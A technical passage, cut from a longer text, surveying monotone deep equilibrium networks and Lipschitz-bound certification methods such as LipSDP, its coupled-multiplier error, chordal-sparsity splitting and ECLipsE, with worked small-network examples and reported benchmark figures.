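which is at most (1 − 2αm + α²L²)‖Δz‖². The activation cannot increase it. The whole step is therefore a contraction if 0 < α < 2m/L², and by the Banach theorem an equilibrium exists and the iteration converges to it from any starting point. The original layer may expand distances, but its damped version contracts them. The best guaranteed factor is √(1 − m²/L²), at α = m/L².

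Consider two ReLU neurons with h = (0, 17) and

```
W = |  0   4 |
    | −4   0 |
```

so that z_1 = max(0, 4z_2) and z_2 = max(0, 17 − 4z_1). If z_2 were 0, z_1 would be 0 as well, and z_2 would have to equal 17. So z_2 is positive, z_1 = 4z_2 and z_2 = 17 − 16z_2, and the only equilibrium is (4, 1). Plain iteration from zero never finds it:

(0, 0) → (0, 17) → (68, 17) → (68, 0) → (0, 0).

The second neuron excites the first, which inhibits the second. With undamped updates, each neuron reacts at full strength to an outdated value of the other, so this negative feedback overshoots.

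The symmetric part of W is zero, so m = 1, and L = √17. The damped iteration therefore converges for every α below 2/17, or about 0.118. This limit is exact because both neurons are active near (4, 1), where each step multiplies the length of the error by √(1 − 2α + 17α²), which exceeds 1 when α is larger than 2/17. At the best value, α = 1/17, the factor is 0.970, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 152 steps.

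If W is symmetric, the equilibrium solves an optimization problem. Kolter shows that for ReLU the equilibrium minimizes ½zᵀ(I − W)z − zᵀh over all z ≥ 0, and that forward-backward splitting is projected gradient descent on this function. Revay and colleagues state a similar result without requiring symmetry, but a quadratic function cannot represent the antisymmetric part of W. In the example, their objective reduces to ½‖z‖² − 17z_2, whose minimizer over z ≥ 0 is (0, 17) rather than the equilibrium (4, 1). The equilibrium still exists because the contraction argument does not depend on an objective.

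### Peaceman-Rachford splitting

Forward-backward splitting becomes slow when L is much larger than m. Peaceman-Rachford splitting solves a linear system at every step and in return tolerates any positive α. It keeps an auxiliary vector q and repeats four operations:

1. Apply the activation: z = σ_α(q).
2. Reflect q through the result: r = 2z − q.
3. Solve for the linear part: t = (I + α(I − W))⁻¹(r + αh).
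4. Reflect again: replace q by 2t − r.

If q no longer changes, then 2t − r = q, which together with r = 2z − q gives t = z. The linear system then reads αF(z) = z − q, while z = σ_α(q) means q − z ∈ αG(z). Adding the two gives 0 ∈ F(z) + G(z), so z is the equilibrium. (One displayed equation in Winston and Kolter has a minus sign before αh, but their pseudocode has the correct plus.)

To see why the method converges, compare two runs. Operations 1 and 2 never increase the distance between them, since 2σ_α(q) − q has slopes between −1 and 1. For ReLU it is simply |q|. Suppose the two values of t differ by δ. The values of r then differ by δ + α(I − W)δ, and the new values of q by δ − α(I − W)δ. The squared lengths of these vectors differ by 4α δᵀ(I − W)δ, which is at least 4αm‖δ‖². Since the difference in r is at most (1 + αL)‖δ‖ long, each round shrinks the distance by at least the factor

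√(1 − 4αm/(1 + αL)²),

which is below 1 for every α > 0. Its smallest value is √(1 − m/L), at α = 1/L. The ratio m/L now enters to the first power instead of the second. In the example with equilibrium (4, 1), α = 1/4 gives an actual factor of at most 0.78, so a hundredfold reduction takes at most 19 steps instead of 152.

For a trained network the gap is similar. Li and colleagues trained a monDEQ with 100 ReLU neurons on MNIST and obtained m = 0.227 and L = 1.845, which give best guaranteed factors of 0.992 for forward-backward splitting and 0.936 for Peaceman-Rachford. Reducing the error by a factor of 100,000 could therefore take about 1,500 forward-backward steps or 175 Peaceman-Rachford steps. Forward-backward splitting needed 424 iterations to bring the relative residual below 10⁻⁵, so its guarantee is moderately pessimistic.

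For n neurons, a forward-backward step takes on the order of n² operations per input. Peaceman-Rachford needs about n³ more operations to form the inverse, but only once per weight update. All iterations and all examples in the batch can reuse the inverse.

Strong monotonicity also tells the user how far an approximate solution is from the exact one. Li and colleagues note that any state ẑ, together with any ĝ in G(ẑ), satisfies

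‖ẑ − z*‖ ≤ ‖F(ẑ) + ĝ‖/m.

Applying the layer once gives a suitable ĝ. If the solver stops at z and the layer maps z to z⁺, then ‖z⁺ − z*‖ ≤ ‖W(z⁺ − z)‖/m. Unlike the residual bound for contractions, this bound holds even if the layer expands distances.

### Gradients

Training requires the matrix I − JW to be invertible, where J contains the activation slopes at the equilibrium. Suppose v = JWv. Each entry v_i is then a slope between 0 and 1 times (Wv)_i, so v_i(Wv)_i ≥ v_i². Summing over the neurons gives vᵀWv ≥ ‖v‖². The condition on W gives vᵀWv ≤ (1 − m)‖v‖², so v must be zero. I − JW is therefore invertible, and the gradient is always finite.

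This proof uses only one property of J, that its entries lie in [0, 1], so it covers all 2ⁿ combinations of slopes 0 and 1.

The same solvers compute the gradient. Let p be the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to b. The transposed system for backpropagation is equivalent to

p = J(Wᵀp + (∂ℓ/∂z)ᵀ),

which is an equilibrium equation with Wᵀ in place of W and multiplication by J in place of the activation. Wᵀ has the same symmetric part as W, and ‖I − Wᵀ‖ = ‖I − W‖, so m, L and the convergence guarantees carry over. Peaceman-Rachford can reuse the transpose of the inverse from the forward pass.

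### Convolutions and the Fourier transform

In an image model, W is a convolution, and computing the inverse directly is impractical. With 81 channels on a 32-by-32 image, the state has 82,944 entries, and inverting a matrix of that size takes on the order of 6 × 10¹⁴ operations.

Winston and Kolter avoid this with the Fourier transform, which turns a circular convolution (one that wraps around the image borders) into a separate multiplication at each frequency. With c channels and an s-by-s image, I + α(I − W) becomes s² independent c × c blocks, and the solver inverts each block once. To apply the inverse to a state, it transforms every channel, multiplies by the inverted block at each frequency and transforms back. The example has 1,024 blocks of size 81 × 81, and inverting them takes about a million times fewer operations than inverting the full matrix. Applying the inverse takes work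 of the same order as an ordinary convolution, though in practice it was two to three times slower.

Wrapping lets one edge of the image influence the opposite edge. To prevent this, the network can pad the hidden image with a border and have the activation set the border to zero. Replacing an entry with zero is a proximal operator, so the theory still applies. Because W contains the product AᵀA, two 3-by-3 convolutions A and B produce a W with a 5-by-5 kernel.

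Their multi-tier model holds the hidden image at three resolutions, with connections within each tier and from each tier to the next coarser one. To keep W in this form, A and B have the same block structure, and the connection from tier 1 to tier 2 must be

W_21 = −2A_22ᵀA_21.

The diagonal block for tier 1 then contains the extra term −A_21ᵀA_21. A stronger connection to the next tier forces more self-inhibition in the sending tier, unless A_22 grows instead. This trade-off comes from using one Euclidean inequality for the whole network. Existence alone does not require it, since a block-triangular network is well-posed whenever its diagonal blocks are. The solver inverts the operator one tier at a time, with a correction for the downsampling convolutions, which mix frequencies.

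### The experiments of 2020

At the time, the main alternative with a guaranteed unique output was the neural ODE, whose hidden state follows a learned differential equation for a fixed time. The augmented neural ODE adds dimensions to the state. Winston and Kolter compared both on CIFAR-10 with monDEQs that used ReLU, m = 1 and Peaceman-Rachford splitting. They also trained the larger models on randomly cropped and flipped images.

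| Model | Parameters | Cropped and flipped images | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | 172,000 | no | 55.3% |
| Augmented neural ODE | 172,000 | no | 58.9% |
| monDEQ, one convolution | 172,000 | no | 74.0% |
| monDEQ, multi-tier | 170,000 | no | 72.0% |
| Neural ODE | 1 million | yes | 59.9%, then diverged |
| Augmented neural ODE | 1 million | yes | 73.4%, then diverged |
| monDEQ, one convolution | 854,000 | yes | 82.0% |
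| monDEQ, multi-tier | 1 million | yes | 89.0% |

The multi-tier structure gave no advantage in the small model but added seven percentage points of accuracy in the large one. On SVHN, a dataset of photographs of house numbers, the small multi-tier monDEQ reached 92.4 percent, compared with 83.5 percent for the augmented neural ODE. On MNIST, the fully connected monDEQ reached 98.1 percent, no better than the augmented neural ODE's 98.2 percent, but the convolutional versions reached about 99 percent.

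The small monDEQ also trained faster on CIFAR-10, taking 1.4 hours, compared with 4.4 for the neural ODE and 3.3 for the augmented neural ODE. It averaged 20 solver iterations per batch, while the two ODE models needed 96 and 90 function evaluations, respectively. The large multi-tier model took 16 hours to train.

Winston and Kolter also tried to train standard DEQs with the same structure as the small multi-tier model, using Broyden's method. With unconstrained weights, training diverged within a few epochs, even when the solver was allowed 300 iterations. It also diverged with the monotone parameterization, so the weight constraint alone does not explain the stability of monDEQs. The constraint guaranteed that an equilibrium existed for every input, but Broyden's method, which has no matching guarantee of convergence, apparently did not find it reliably enough.

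Because L grew during training, Peaceman-Rachford splitting needed more and more iterations in both the forward and backward passes. The researchers kept retuning α and accepted a loose tolerance of 10⁻², which they say did not hurt performance. On the fully trained large model, forward-backward splitting failed to converge for α above 0.125, and Peaceman-Rachford with a well-chosen α was much faster.

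An accuracy of 89 percent was good for a model with a guaranteed equilibrium but lower than that of conventional networks. In his later talk, Kolter says that monotone networks perform worse in practice than normal DEQs and presents them as useful for theory.

### Sensitivity controlled by the monotonicity constant

The uniqueness proof compares two solutions for the same input. Comparing solutions for different inputs gives a Lipschitz bound. If the inputs differ by Δx, subtracting the two inclusions leaves

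(I − W)Δz − UΔx + Δg = 0.

Taking the inner product with Δz and dropping the non-negative term from G gives m‖Δz‖² ≤ ΔzᵀUΔx ≤ ‖Δz‖‖U‖‖Δx‖. Therefore

‖Δz‖ ≤ (‖U‖/m)‖Δx‖ and ‖Δy‖ ≤ (‖W_o‖‖U‖/m)‖Δx‖.

*Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* (Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter, 2021) introduced this bound. It does not include the norm of W or any notion of depth, whereas earlier bounds for layered networks become much looser as layers are added. In the example with W = (0, 4; −4, 0) and U = W_o = I, the bound gives γ = 1. This is the exact Lipschitz constant, because when the first neuron is inactive, the second passes changes in its input through unchanged.

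The same argument bounds the effect of changing the weights. Pabbaraju and colleagues use such a bound to limit the gap between training and test error without the exponential dependence on depth of comparable results. For a change from W to W + ΔW with new equilibrium z̃, Li and colleagues prove

‖z̃ − z*‖ ≤ (‖ΔW‖/m)‖z̃‖.

This is because z̃ is also the equilibrium of the original network with ΔW z̃ added to h. The monotonicity constant falls by at most ‖ΔW‖, so the changed network has a unique equilibrium if ‖ΔW‖ < m.

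They tested this on their MNIST network by rounding the weights to fewer bits. At 3 and 4 bits, where ‖ΔW‖ was 5.36 and 2.66 times m, forward-backward splitting did not reach an equilibrium in 2,000 steps, though one may still have existed. At 5 bits, ‖ΔW‖ was still 1.25 times m, but the solver converged because the actual constant after rounding was positive, at 0.045. It needed about 1,730 iterations, compared with 424 before rounding. At 8 bits, it needed about 450, and accuracy was essentially unchanged. Rounding the weights during training produced a 4-bit network that converged, with 96.78 percent accuracy compared with 98.22 percent for the original.

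### How tight the bound is

Pabbaraju and colleagues call their bounds "simple-yet-tight". Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, using a monDEQ with 87 ReLU neurons, trained on MNIST with m = 20. The formula gave a Euclidean bound of 4.80, only 3 percent above the 4.67 they got from a semidefinite program, a convex optimization over matrices. The semidefinite program needed far more computation, taking about half an hour. Both values are upper bounds, so the comparison does not show how close either is to the true constant.

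In the maximum norm, the formula gave a much looser bound than the semidefinite program, about 824 compared with 109. Converting the Euclidean bound to this norm multiplies it by the square root of the number of pixels, which is 28 for MNIST. A monDEQ's guarantee is therefore much more informative about changes of small Euclidean length than about small changes to every pixel at once.

Attacks on the network give a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant, which is at least the ratio of output change to input change for any pair of inputs. Revay and colleagues searched for pairs with a large ratio on MNIST and found 7.75 for a monDEQ and 239 for an equilibrium network with unconstrained weights. The test errors were almost the same, 2.04 and 2.08 percent. On this easy task, the condition on W was associated with far lower observed sensitivity and no loss of accuracy, even though the training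 set no target for sensitivity.

To control sensitivity, training has to limit the whole product ‖W_o‖‖U‖/m, because a large m alone does not make a network insensitive. With ReLU, replacing I − W by c(I − W), U by cU and b by cb for any c > 0 leaves every equilibrium unchanged, because each neuron still satisfies the same equations and inequalities. This multiplies m by c but does not change ‖U‖/m or m/L. The network of Chen and colleagues has m = 20, but its ‖W_o‖‖U‖ of 96 offsets most of the effect. The rescaling also helps explain why Winston and Kolter found that accuracy barely changed for m between 0.01 and 1, since every value of m allows the same functions if U and b are free.

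Even that product can be far too large, because it takes the worst case separately for the input weights U, the equilibrium and the output weights W_o. Suppose W = 0, the input feeds only the first of two neurons, with weight 1, and the output depends only on the second, also with weight 1. Changing the input never changes the output, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product is 1. A tighter bound has to consider U, W and W_o together.

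## Bounding sensitivity with quadratic constraints and semidefinite programming

A bound that treats U, W and W_o together starts from one quadratic inequality for each activation. Solving a semidefinite program (SDP) then gives the smallest γ that this method can derive from all the inequalities at once. An SDP minimizes a linear objective subject to linear matrix inequalities (LMIs). Each LMI requires a symmetric matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to have no negative eigenvalues (or no positive ones).

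### One inequality for each activation

Let v = Wz + Ux + b be the vector that enters the activations, so that z_i = σ(v_i). Take two inputs and write Δ for the difference between the two resulting values of any quantity. If σ has slopes between 0 and 1, Δz_i lies between 0 and Δv_i, so

Δz_i (Δv_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0.

This is an incremental quadratic constraint, a quadratic inequality relating the difference between any two inputs of a function to the difference between the corresponding outputs. The uniqueness proof for monotone networks summed these inequalities over all neurons with equal weights, and the improvement here comes from choosing the weights instead.

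For an activation with slopes between α and β, the inequality becomes

(Δz_i − αΔv_i)(βΔv_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0.

With slope bounds α = −0.13 and β = 1.13, the constraint covers GELU. A narrower slope interval gives a tighter bound. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that the logistic sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. Using [0, 1/4] instead of [0, 1] reduces the final bound by a factor of four per hidden layer. The rest of this section uses slopes between 0 and 1.

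### From many inequalities to one matrix

Consider a network with one hidden layer and no feedback, so v = Ux + b and y = W_o z + b_y. The number γ is a Lipschitz bound if

γ²‖Δx‖² − ‖W_oΔz‖² ≥ 0

for every pair Δx, Δz that satisfies the n activation inequalities. Checking this directly is difficult, because the set of such pairs is not convex. The S-procedure replaces it with a stronger condition that is easy to check. Choose a non-negative weight λ_i for each inequality, and require

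γ²‖Δx‖² − ‖W_oΔz‖² − 2 Σ_i λ_i Δz_i ((UΔx)_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0

for all Δx and Δz, whether or not they satisfy the activation inequalities. If they do satisfy them, the sum is non-negative, so γ²‖Δx‖² must be at least ‖W_oΔz‖², which is the Lipschitz bound.

The diagonal matrix Λ with the entries λ_i is the multiplier. The left-hand side is a quadratic function of Δx and Δz, and it is non-negative everywhere exactly when

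```
| γ²I         −UᵀΛ        |
| −ΛU    2Λ − W_oᵀW_o     |  ⪰ 0.
```

The unknowns γ² and λ_1, …, λ_n enter this matrix linearly, so an SDP solver can find the smallest γ² for which suitable λ_i exist. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced this program as LipSDP.

LipSDP gives the true constant, 0, in the example where the input feeds only one neuron and the output depends only on another. The product of norms there was 1. For the neuron that the output depends on, Δv_2 = 0, so its inequality becomes −Δz_2² ≥ 0. With λ_1 = 0 and λ_2 = 1/2, the LMI holds for γ = 0.

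Control engineers developed this way of reasoning for feedback loops. In the Lur'e problem, from the 1940s, a linear system feeds its output through a nonlinear component and back into its own input. The engineer knows only that the component's graph lies between two straight lines, and wants a condition that guarantees stability for every such component. This property is called absolute stability. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, trace the use of slope restrictions on neural networks to this problem. Megretski and Rantzer (1997), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, brought many of the later results into one framework. In their method, the engineer describes each nonlinear or uncertain component by quadratic inequalities between its input and output signals, combines the inequalities using multipliers, and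 then checks a condition on the remaining linear part. A neural network has the same structure, with the weights as the linear part and the activations as the nonlinear component. Its signals are vectors rather than functions of time, so the constraints contain no integrals.

### Two small networks

Two networks with one input and two ReLU neurons show what the inequalities gain and what they miss. The ramp network,

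y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1),

is 0 for negative x, rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and then stays at 1. The identity network,

y = relu(x) − relu(−x),

always returns x. Both have a Lipschitz constant of 1. In both, U and W_o each have length √2, so the product of the layer norms is 2.

For the ramp network, Δv_1 = Δv_2 = Δx. With γ = 1 and λ_1 = λ_2 = 1, the expression in the S-procedure simplifies to

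Δx² − (Δz_1 − Δz_2)² − 2Δz_1(Δx − Δz_1) − 2Δz_2(Δx − Δz_2) = (Δx − Δz_1 − Δz_2)²,

which is never negative. LipSDP therefore certifies a bound of 1, the exact constant. The product of norms uses only the fact that the slopes are at most 1 in absolute value. That would allow one neuron to rise and the other to fall as x increases, for a total change of 2Δx. The activation inequalities exclude this, because they place both Δz_1 and Δz_2 between 0 and Δx.

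LipSDP gives a bound of 2 for the identity network, no better than the product. The differences Δx = 1, Δz_1 = 1 and Δz_2 = −1 satisfy both inequalities and give Δy = 2, so no choice of multipliers can certify a smaller bound. These differences correspond to both neurons being active at once, but in this network one is active only for positive x and the other only for negative x. LipSDP can't use this fact because it depends on the biases, which cancel when one takes differences. The network relu(x) − relu(1 − x) has the same weights and therefore the same LMI, and its slope is 2 between x = 0 and x = 1. Any method that ignores the biases must therefore return at least 2 for both networks.

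For networks with one input, one output and one hidden layer, the LipSDP bound even has a formula. Let p_i = w_i u_i be the product of neuron i's output and input weights. Then

γ = ½ ( |Σ_i p_i| + Σ_i |p_i| ),

which is the sum of the positive products or the absolute sum of the negative ones, whichever is larger. If no input weight is zero, the multipliers λ_i = γ|w_i/u_i| satisfy the LMI. No smaller value is possible, because some choice of biases makes all the neurons in the larger group active at the same input and all the others inactive. LipSDP thus returns the exact worst case over all biases.

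The worst case can be far from the actual network. Kuang and colleagues consider d neurons, with d even, whose outputs enter with alternating signs:

y = Σ_i (−1)^i relu(x + b_i).

If all the biases are equal, the terms cancel and the output is constant. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the Lipschitz constant is d/2. By the formula, LipSDP gives d/2 in both cases, so with 100 neurons it gives a Lipschitz bound of 50 for a constant function. Kuang and colleagues add that such losses can compound exponentially with depth.

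### Several layers

For a deep network, with its hidden states stacked into one vector as in the first section, v includes the term Wz, and the lower-right block of the LMI becomes

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − W_oᵀW_o.

Nothing in the derivation requires W to be triangular, which is why the same LMI can serve for equilibrium networks. With three hidden layers, weight matrices W_1, W_2 and W_3, and an output matrix V that acts on the last layer, the full condition is

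```
| γ²I        −W_1ᵀΛ_1    0            0           |
| −Λ_1W_1    2Λ_1        −W_2ᵀΛ_2     0           |
| 0          −Λ_2W_2     2Λ_2         −W_3ᵀΛ_3    |  ⪰ 0.
| 0          0           −Λ_3W_3      2Λ_3 − VᵀV  |
```

Only neighboring layers share a nonzero block, a pattern that faster methods exploit.

Fazlyab and colleagues offer versions with different numbers of unknowns. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, as above. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which makes it faster but less accurate. Neither can give a worse bound than the product of the layer norms, because that product corresponds to one particular solution of the LMI. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) shows this correspondence. In the scaling used here, the solution gives every neuron in a layer a multiplier equal to the product of the squared norms of all later weight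 matrices.

On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller bounds than the two earlier methods that Fazlyab and colleagues tested. They also report that their bounds almost equal the true constant, based on a comparison with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, ‖VW_5⋯W_1‖, which they describe as a lower bound on the true constant. This is incorrect for ReLU networks. In the identity network, for example, the product of the weight matrices is 2, but the true constant is 1. The norm is still a lower bound on any value LipSDP can return, because setting every slope to 1 satisfies all the activation inequalities. Close agreement therefore shows that better multipliers would hardly improve the bound, but the true constant of a ReLU network could still be well below it.

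### The error in the coupled multipliers

The original paper had a third version, LipSDP-Network, which added an inequality for every pair of neurons and was supposed to be the most accurate, but these extra inequalities are false.

They come from a correct observation. Two neurons with the same activation apply one function to two numbers, v_1 and v_2. At a single network input, the slope restriction therefore gives

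(z_1 − z_2)((v_1 − v_2) − (z_1 − z_2)) ≥ 0.

LipSDP-Network uses this inequality with every quantity replaced by its change between two network inputs:

(Δz_1 − Δz_2)((Δv_1 − Δv_2) − (Δz_1 − Δz_2)) ≥ 0.

The attempted proof shifts the activation so that its value at one of the network inputs becomes the origin. But the size of the shift depends on each neuron's v_i. After the shift, the two neurons no longer share a function, so the argument that relies on a common function does not apply.

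The ramp network shows the consequences. Between x = 0 and x = 1, both neurons receive the change Δv_1 = Δv_2 = 1, but only the first responds, so Δz_1 = 1 and Δz_2 = 0. The left-hand side of the coupled inequality is then 1 · (0 − 1) = −1. In fact, because Δv_1 and Δv_2 are always equal in this network, the inequality reads −(Δz_1 − Δz_2)² ≥ 0, which would force the output to be constant. With a weight of 1/2 on this inequality and zero on the others, the expression in the S-procedure is

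γ²Δx² − Δy² + Δy² = γ²Δx²,

which is non-negative for every γ. The program would certify a bound arbitrarily close to 0 for a network whose constant is 1.

Pauli and colleagues found the error with a very similar network that has two tanh neurons,

y = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

The network approximates the cosine between −π/2 and π/2 to within 0.0843. Its steepest slope is about 0.93, yet the coupled LMI holds for arbitrarily small γ. A pair of ReLU inputs also violates the coupled inequality directly.

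Their repair is to allow only diagonal multipliers, which leaves LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer intact, but any result that used the coupling must be discarded. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) coupled each neuron with up to τ of its neighbors in the stacked vector, and their estimates fell by at least an order of magnitude as τ grew. In a footnote added after publication, they acknowledge the counterexample and state that in general only τ = 0 certifies the Lipschitz constant, so the smaller estimates are not guaranteed bounds. They also report that Fazlyab and colleagues have since amended their claim.

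Valid constraints that connect different neurons do exist for ReLU. Both z_i and z_i − v_i are non-negative, and their product is zero. Multiplying non-negative quantities from different neurons gives further inequalities, such as

z_i z_j ≥ 0 and (z_i − v_i)(z_j − v_j) ≥ 0.

These are enough to settle the identity network, where v_1 = x and v_2 = −x. The products z_1(z_1 − x) and z_2(z_2 + x) are zero, so expanding the square gives

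(y − x)² = (z_1 − z_2 − x)² = −(z_1 − x)(z_2 + x) − z_1z_2 ≤ 0.

Hence y = x for every input, and the constant is 1. The argument works because it uses the states themselves, which depend on the biases. Proving a Lipschitz bound for a general network this way requires putting the states for both inputs into the LMI instead of their difference. This roughly doubles the size of the matrix, and the number of possible pairings grows with the square of the number of neurons.

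Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, describe all the quadratic inequalities that a layer of ReLU neurons satisfies, including all those on differences. The inequalities on differences can reduce the loss in the S-procedure when there are many neurons. They cannot bring the bound for the identity network below 2, because the same weights with other biases produce a slope of 2. A method by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler (2026) works with two copies of the network. Kuang and colleagues note that this method reduces some of the losses of the standard SDP, but does so by running an exponential-time algorithm around that SDP.

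### Why the exact constant is out of reach

Closely approximating the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard. Li, Liu and You (2026) prove in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the constant within a factor smaller than 22/21, or about 1.05. This holds even for networks with a single input and a single output.

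Their proof encodes a logic problem in the slopes of a network. In MAX-2SAT, one has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which is an "or" of two variables or their negations. The task is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. The tent function

g(x) = relu(2x) − 2 relu(2x − 1)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Composing it with itself n times folds the interval into 2ⁿ equal pieces, one for each assignment of the variables. Further ReLU neurons compute the clauses, so that on each piece the output is a small tent whose steepness is 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies. The network has a number of layers proportional to n and a width proportional to n plus the number of clauses. Its Lipschitz constant is 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies, so a good enough approximation of the constant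 would solve a problem that is known to be hard to approximate.

Exact methods such as mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound search can take time exponential in the network size. An SDP takes polynomial time, so unless P = NP, it must leave a gap of at least about 5 percent on some networks. The gap can be much larger even on an easy example such as the identity network.

### Splitting the large matrix

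LipSDP runs in polynomial time but can still be slow. On a nine-core computer, LipSDP-Neuron took 28 seconds for a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000, which is roughly cubic growth. LipSDP-Layer took 18 and 473 seconds. The largest network that Fazlyab and colleagues tested had 500 layers of 100 neurons, 50,000 in total. They split it into subnetworks of five layers, bounded each one separately and multiplied the bounds, which took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 with LipSDP-Layer. Multiplying the bounds has the same weakness at every split as the norm product, because the input change that most affects one subnetwork may not be one that the previous subnetwork can produce.

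Xue and colleagues split the matrix without changing the answer. In the LMI for several layers, every nonzero entry lies in a block that covers two neighboring layers, and consecutive blocks overlap. By a theorem on matrices with this pattern, known as chordal sparsity, the whole matrix has no negative eigenvalue exactly when it is a sum of matrices without negative eigenvalues, each confined to one block. The solver can therefore work with many small matrices. For a network with 49 hidden layers of 50 neurons and two inputs, this replaces one constraint on a matrix of size 2,452 with constraints on matrices of size about 100.

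In tests on 50 random networks with widths of 10 to 50 and depths of 5 to 50, this version was much faster than LipSDP beyond a depth of about 20. At depths up to 10, it was not always faster because the solver also has to ensure that the small matrices add up to the large one. The method also needs more computing resources than the original.

In a 2024 ICLR paper, Wang, Hu and colleagues reformulated the semidefinite program (SDP) as the optimization of a function that contains a largest eigenvalue. Standard SDP solvers factorize large matrices at every step, but first-order methods need only gradients and can solve the reformulated problem with much less memory. Even so, Syed and Hu judge that methods based on LipSDP remain much less scalable than the norm product.

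### Going through the network layer by layer

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, avoid the large matrix by choosing the multipliers one layer at a time. They measure the change at each layer in that layer's own weighted norm, and choose the norms so that the measured change never increases from one layer to the next.

Write z_0 = x and P_0 = I, and divide all the multipliers by γ². For layer k, the activation inequalities give

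2 Δz_kᵀΛ_kΔz_k ≤ 2 Δz_kᵀΛ_kW_kΔz_{k−1}.

For any positive definite P_{k−1}, the right-hand side is at most

Δz_{k−1}ᵀP_{k−1}Δz_{k−1} + Δz_kᵀΛ_kW_kP_{k−1}⁻¹W_kᵀΛ_kΔz_k.

Moving the last term to the left gives Δz_kᵀP_kΔz_k ≤ Δz_{k−1}ᵀP_{k−1}Δz_{k−1} with

P_k = 2Λ_k − Λ_kW_kP_{k−1}⁻¹W_kᵀΛ_k.

If every P_k is positive definite, these inequalities form a chain from the last hidden layer, L, back to the input, and the Lipschitz bound is

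γ = √( σ_max( V P_L⁻¹ Vᵀ ) ),

where σ_max is the largest singular value. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, prove that this is the best bound for the given multipliers. One can therefore take approximate multipliers from any solver and compute a valid bound from them, as long as every P_k is positive definite.

ECLipsE solves a small SDP for each layer. Its faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no SDP at all and sets

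Λ_k = I / σ_max(Γ_k), where Γ_k = W_kP_{k−1}⁻¹W_kᵀ.

Xu and Sivaranjani report that both methods are significantly faster than earlier SDP methods and give comparable bounds. Both are designed for fully connected networks, so a convolutional network has to be written out as a large fully connected one. Xu and Sivaranjani leave residual networks to future work.

Choosing each multiplier without regard to later layers has a price. For the ramp network, Γ_1 is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones and ECLipsE-Fast sets both multipliers to 1/2. The resulting bound is √2, between LipSDP and the norm product:

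| Network | True constant | Norm product | ECLipsE-Fast | LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu(x) − relu(x − 1) | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| relu(x) − relu(−x) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Syed and Hu start from the observation that P_k is positive definite exactly when

Λ_k⁻¹ ≻ ½Γ_k,

meaning that the difference of the two sides has only positive eigenvalues. Any rule that finds a diagonal matrix above ½Γ_k therefore gives a Lipschitz bound. They propose four:

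- ECLipsE-SN multiplies the choice of ECLipsE-Fast by a number c between 0 and 2.
- ECLipsE-GC replaces the largest singular value with the absolute row sums of Γ_k, one for each neuron, by the Gershgorin circle theorem.
- ECLipsE-GCS does the same after rescaling the neurons.
- ECLipsE-Shift separates the diagonal of ½Γ_k and bounds only the remainder by its largest singular value.

For the ramp network, ECLipsE-SN gives the bound √(2/c), which approaches the exact value 1 as c approaches 2. For the identity network, c = 1 is best, and any other value gives a bound above 2. No single c suits every network, so Syed and Hu try several values and all the rules, and keep the smallest result, since each one is a valid bound.

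The following table gives their bounds for two three-layer networks trained on MNIST and for a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons.

| Method | MNIST, 100 neurons per layer | MNIST, 400 neurons per layer | Random, 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLipsE-Fast | 18.79 | 19.92 | 74.57 |
| ECLipsE-SN | 17.40 | 19.04 | 74.57 |
| ECLipsE-GC | 18.23 | 21.38 | 67.64 |
| ECLipsE-GCS | 17.71 | 19.92 | 91.33 |
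| ECLipsE-Shift | 17.32 | 18.92 | 74.40 |

The best rule lowers the bound by 5 to 9 percent on these networks, but which rule is best varies among them. The row-sum methods also ran faster than ECLipsE-Fast because they don't need singular values.

### How much of the gain comes from rescaling

One thing the multipliers do is compensate for how individual neurons are scaled. Rescaling ReLU neurons, as in the section on contraction, leaves the network's output unchanged but can make the norm product arbitrarily large. The LipSDP-Neuron bound stays the same because the multipliers adjust.

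Kuang and colleagues measured this effect on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons. The norm product was 26.78. Rescaling the neurons to minimize the product reduced it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, while ECLipsE reached 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling alone accounted for 54 percent of ECLipsE's improvement and took about a tenth of the time. For some other networks, such as those trained with an adaptive optimizer, the remaining difference between the two bounds almost disappeared.

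The rest of the improvement comes from the sign of the slopes, which no rescaling can capture. For a network with one input, one output and one hidden layer, the rescaled product is at least Σ|p_i|, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This sum is 2 for the ramp network, so rescaling does not improve the bound, while LipSDP halves it.

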